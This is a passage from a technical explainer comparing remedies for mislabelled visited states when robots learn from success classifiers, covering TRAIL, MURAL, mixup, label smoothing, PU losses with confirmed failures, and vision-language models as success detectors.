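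With the constraint, the reward on the lifting task with two irrelevant blocks rose from about 30 to about 180 out of 200. Spectral normalization, which did so well in the large comparison of regularizers, still failed on that task. On ordinary lifting, where GAIL already scored about 165, TRAIL scored about 155. On the two tasks where the team varied the number of early images, anywhere from 1 to 20 worked well. Performance gradually fell beyond 20, presumably because later images show progress on the task.

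TRAIL doesn't always beat PU learning. In the tests on stored robot attempts by Żołna and colleagues, the average returns were:

| Task | Ordinary regularization | PU loss | TRAIL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 173 | 214 | 224 |
| Stack Banana | 232 | 257 | 178 |

The difference between PU learning and TRAIL on Slide is well within the variation between runs, but TRAIL did much worse on Stack Banana.

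A success classifier's positive examples show only the outcome, such as a book already on the shelf, so they come with no early images. The person could also photograph the shelf before putting the book on it, in the same light and from the same position, and the classifier could be required to treat these photographs and the robot's early images alike. This would deal with a difference in lighting between the person's photographs and the robot's images, but not with a difference that appears only in the finished scene, such as a different copy of the book.

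TRAIL leaves the false negatives in the training data. Even if it removed every irrelevant difference, the ideal score for a success would still be 1/(1 + η), as in ordinary PN training.

Żołna and colleagues deal with the labels separately by ending attempts early. They restart an attempt once the current score has exceeded the attempt's median score for 10 steps in a row. If the book robot succeeds after 20 steps and would otherwise stay put until step 200, 90% of its images would be successes. Stopping it 10 steps after success reduces the share to a third and raises the ideal score from 0.53 to 0.75.

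Agents using this rule matched human performance on three tasks. Stopping on the true reward worked better, which suggests that the rule sometimes stops at the wrong time. A steadily rising score also meets the rule's condition, so the rule can end a promising attempt before the robot succeeds.

### Keeping the score uncertain

An ordinary classifier can give a score near zero to every state that isn't a success, including states on the way to one. *MURAL* keeps the scores of rarely visited states closer to 0.5 with a method called conditional normalized maximum likelihood. To score a state, this method tries both labels and compares how well the classifier can fit each one.

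Take a classifier that learns each state's score separately, and a book placement that appears 10 times in the success examples and 3 times in the visited states:

1. Add the placement to the data once more as a success and retrain. The placement now has 11 "success" labels out of 14, so the classifier gives success a probability of 0.79.
2. Return to the original data, add the placement as a failure and retrain. It now has 4 "failure" labels out of 14, so the classifier gives failure a probability of 0.29.
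3. Divide the first probability by the sum of the two. The score is 0.79 ÷ (0.79 + 0.29) = 0.73.

A state that appears in neither group scores 0.5 because the classifier can accept either label completely, which makes both probabilities 1.

Repeated visits to a true success still lower its score, because every visit is labeled a failure. Balanced batches limit the drop but don't correct it. With 100 success examples and 100 visited states, 40 of them successes that look just like the examples, those successes score 101/142 = 0.711, compared with 0.714 under ordinary PN training.

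Retraining twice for every state would take far too long. *MURAL* instead trains a network in advance so that a single small update for each label closely approximates retraining. It learned faster than VICE on seven simulated tasks and often reached a higher final success rate. These tasks were hard because the goal was difficult to find, so the results are good evidence that *MURAL* helps with exploration early in training. They give little evidence about how it performs when the agent's buffer is already full of successes.

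### Smoothing the labels

Mixup trains a classifier on blends of two images and gives each blend a matching blend of their labels:

blended image = λ × first image + (1 − λ) × second image

blended label = λ × first label + (1 − λ) × second label

λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% success example and 30% dropped book is labelled 0.7. This encourages the score to change gradually, so the robot gets some reward for progress. But if the second image is a successful placement labelled "failure", the blend is still labelled 0.7, even though both images show a success.

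Singh and colleagues found that mixup greatly improved performance on simulated door opening and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced it on pushing a mug. Gradual rewards can also mislead an agent. In a maze example, *MURAL* shows that a classifier with ordinary regularization, such as weight decay, can reward the agent for getting stuck.

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.9 for "success" and 0.1 for "failure". With these values, an ideal score of D becomes 0.1 + 0.8D. The table shows the effect on the reward −log(1 − D).

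| State | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Success when η is 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Success when η is 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.105 |

Smoothing makes the reward for success fall by half instead of by almost three quarters as the agent improves. It doesn't raise the reward late in training, and it gives every failure a small reward. If success ends the attempt, the robot could earn more by dropping the book and waiting 11 steps than by shelving it.

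### Adding confirmed failures

A person who checks visited states finds failures as well as successes. A confirmed failure adds little to PN training, because the state is already labeled as a failure. In PU learning the state is unlabeled, so the confirmation is new information, and "no" answers to active queries become useful too.

Let E₋ now be an average over the confirmed failures. If they are a random sample of the agent's failures, the fully labelled loss is

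R(D) = η E₊[−log D] + (1 − η) E₋[−log(1 − D)]

PU learning replaces the second term with averages over the visited states and the success examples. The same subtraction works for the first term:

η E₊[−log D] = E_π[−log D] − (1 − η) E₋[−log D]

As an idea for future work, Xu and Denil suggest replacing both terms at once:

R(D) = E_π[−log D] + E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E₊[−log(1 − D)] − (1 − η) E₋[−log D]

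On average, this estimate equals the fully labelled loss, but it would be a bad loss to train a neural network on. The success examples and confirmed failures appear only in subtracted terms, which have no lower limit, so the network can reduce the loss indefinitely by memorising those examples. The loss on a visited state is smallest when its score is 0.5.

Suppose η is 0.4. A correct classifier that gives 0.99 to successes and 0.01 to failures has a loss of 0.01. A network that gives 0.9999 to the success examples, 0.0001 to the confirmed failures and 0.5 to every visited state has a loss of −7.8, although it has learned nothing about the robot's own images.

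A safer version keeps both labelled groups in positive terms and combines the ordinary loss with the non-negative PU loss:

R(D) = η E₊[−log D] + (1 − w)(1 − η) E₋[−log(1 − D)] + w max(0, E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E₊[−log(1 − D)])

The weight w ranges from 0, where the failure term uses only confirmed failures, to 1, where it uses only the PU estimate. Apart from the small bias that the floor adds, every value of w gives the fully labelled loss on average.

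This loss still contains η, but a low estimate does less harm. If the robot's successes match the examples and no failure looks like a success, the ideal score for a success is

D = η̂ ÷ (η̂ + w(η − η̂))

If the true share of successes is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.2, PU learning alone gives a success a score of 0.5. The score rises to 0.67 when w is 0.5 and to 0.91 when w is 0.1.

With a low w, the classifier learns little from unlabelled failures, including any new trick the agent finds. Deliberately collected near misses may teach the classifier more than typical failures do, but they aren't a random sample, so the loss would no longer be unbiased. Xu and Denil didn't test a combined loss, so its benefit for a learning agent is unproven.

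### Asking a pretrained model

A pretrained vision-language model can label visited states without being trained on them, so the agent's progress doesn't create false negatives. How well this works depends on how often the model mislabels states.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Models usually did well when an object's movement showed whether the attempt had succeeded, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't fix this. Cropping the image to the relevant part raised the best model's score by about 2 percentage points.

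Five models built specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer general-purpose models may do better.

Results from a single source can look much stronger. *TOPReward* (2026), which derives rewards from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, tested success detection on 279 attempts by low-cost robot arms. Its best version scored a random success higher than a random failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer. But this measures only ranking, and a system that labels states also has to choose a threshold.

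The table shows how such errors would affect the labels in the two bookshelf samples if a model recognised 77% of successes and 77% of failures. This generously assumes that the model judges single images as well as it judges whole attempts.

| Sample of 1,000 visited states | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Successes labelled "success" | 4 | 308 |
| Failures labelled "success" | 229 | 138 |
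| Successes labelled "failure" | 1 | 92 |
| Failures labelled "failure" | 766 | 462 |

Early in training, 98% of the model's "success" labels are wrong, and late in training 31% still are, so it is safer to discard the states with those labels than to use them as new positives. Only the remaining states are then used as negatives. Late in training, this cuts the share of successes among the negatives from 40% to 17%. It also discards failures that resemble successes, which the agent is most likely to exploit, so a person should check some of the discarded states.

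The best threshold depends on what the labels are for. *VLAW* (2026), a method that improves a robot's policy and a learned simulator together, uses a fine-tuned model to pick out successful attempts. Asking the model for a plain "yes" or "no" produced too many false positives, so the system accepts an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8, which greatly reduced them. However, the plain answers had already missed 7 of 22 real successes, and a stricter threshold cannot recover those and may miss more. A system choosing negatives needs a low threshold, so that it leaves out any attempt that might be a success.

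Models also make mistakes on outcomes that look simple to a person. *RoboReward* reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to put it.

There is still little evidence on how better detection affects learning. *RoboJev* (2026) releases an open model for judging robot success but doesn't test it in policy training. Johannsmeier and Narang still train a separate small classifier for each assembly task, because success looks so different from task to task.

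### Comparing the remedies

These remedies address different problems, so a system can combine them. For example, it could use a pretrained model to discard likely successes and TRAIL's constraint to keep the classifier from relying on differences in lighting.

| Remedy | What it needs | Effect on wrong labels | Main failure case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe negatives | A rough η̂ and an upper limit on the success rate | Removes many of them | More attempts succeed than the limit allows |
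| Ending attempts early | A score that rises when the agent succeeds | Keeps many out of the buffer | The attempt ends before the agent succeeds |
| TRAIL's constraint | Images from both sources that show no progress | Leaves them, but blocks shortcuts they encourage | The irrelevant difference appears only in finished scenes |
| *MURAL* | Extra computation for each score | Leaves them, but keeps unfamiliar states near 0.5 | The agent visits the same success often |
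| Mixup or label smoothing | A setting for the amount of smoothing | Leaves them, but makes the reward less extreme | Failures earn enough to make stalling worthwhile |
| Confirmed failures | Labels from a person and a rough η̂ | Reduces the harm from a low η̂ | The agent finds a failure missing from the labelled set |
| Pretrained model | A measured error rate on the task | Removes some of them | Success depends on contact or other fine detail |
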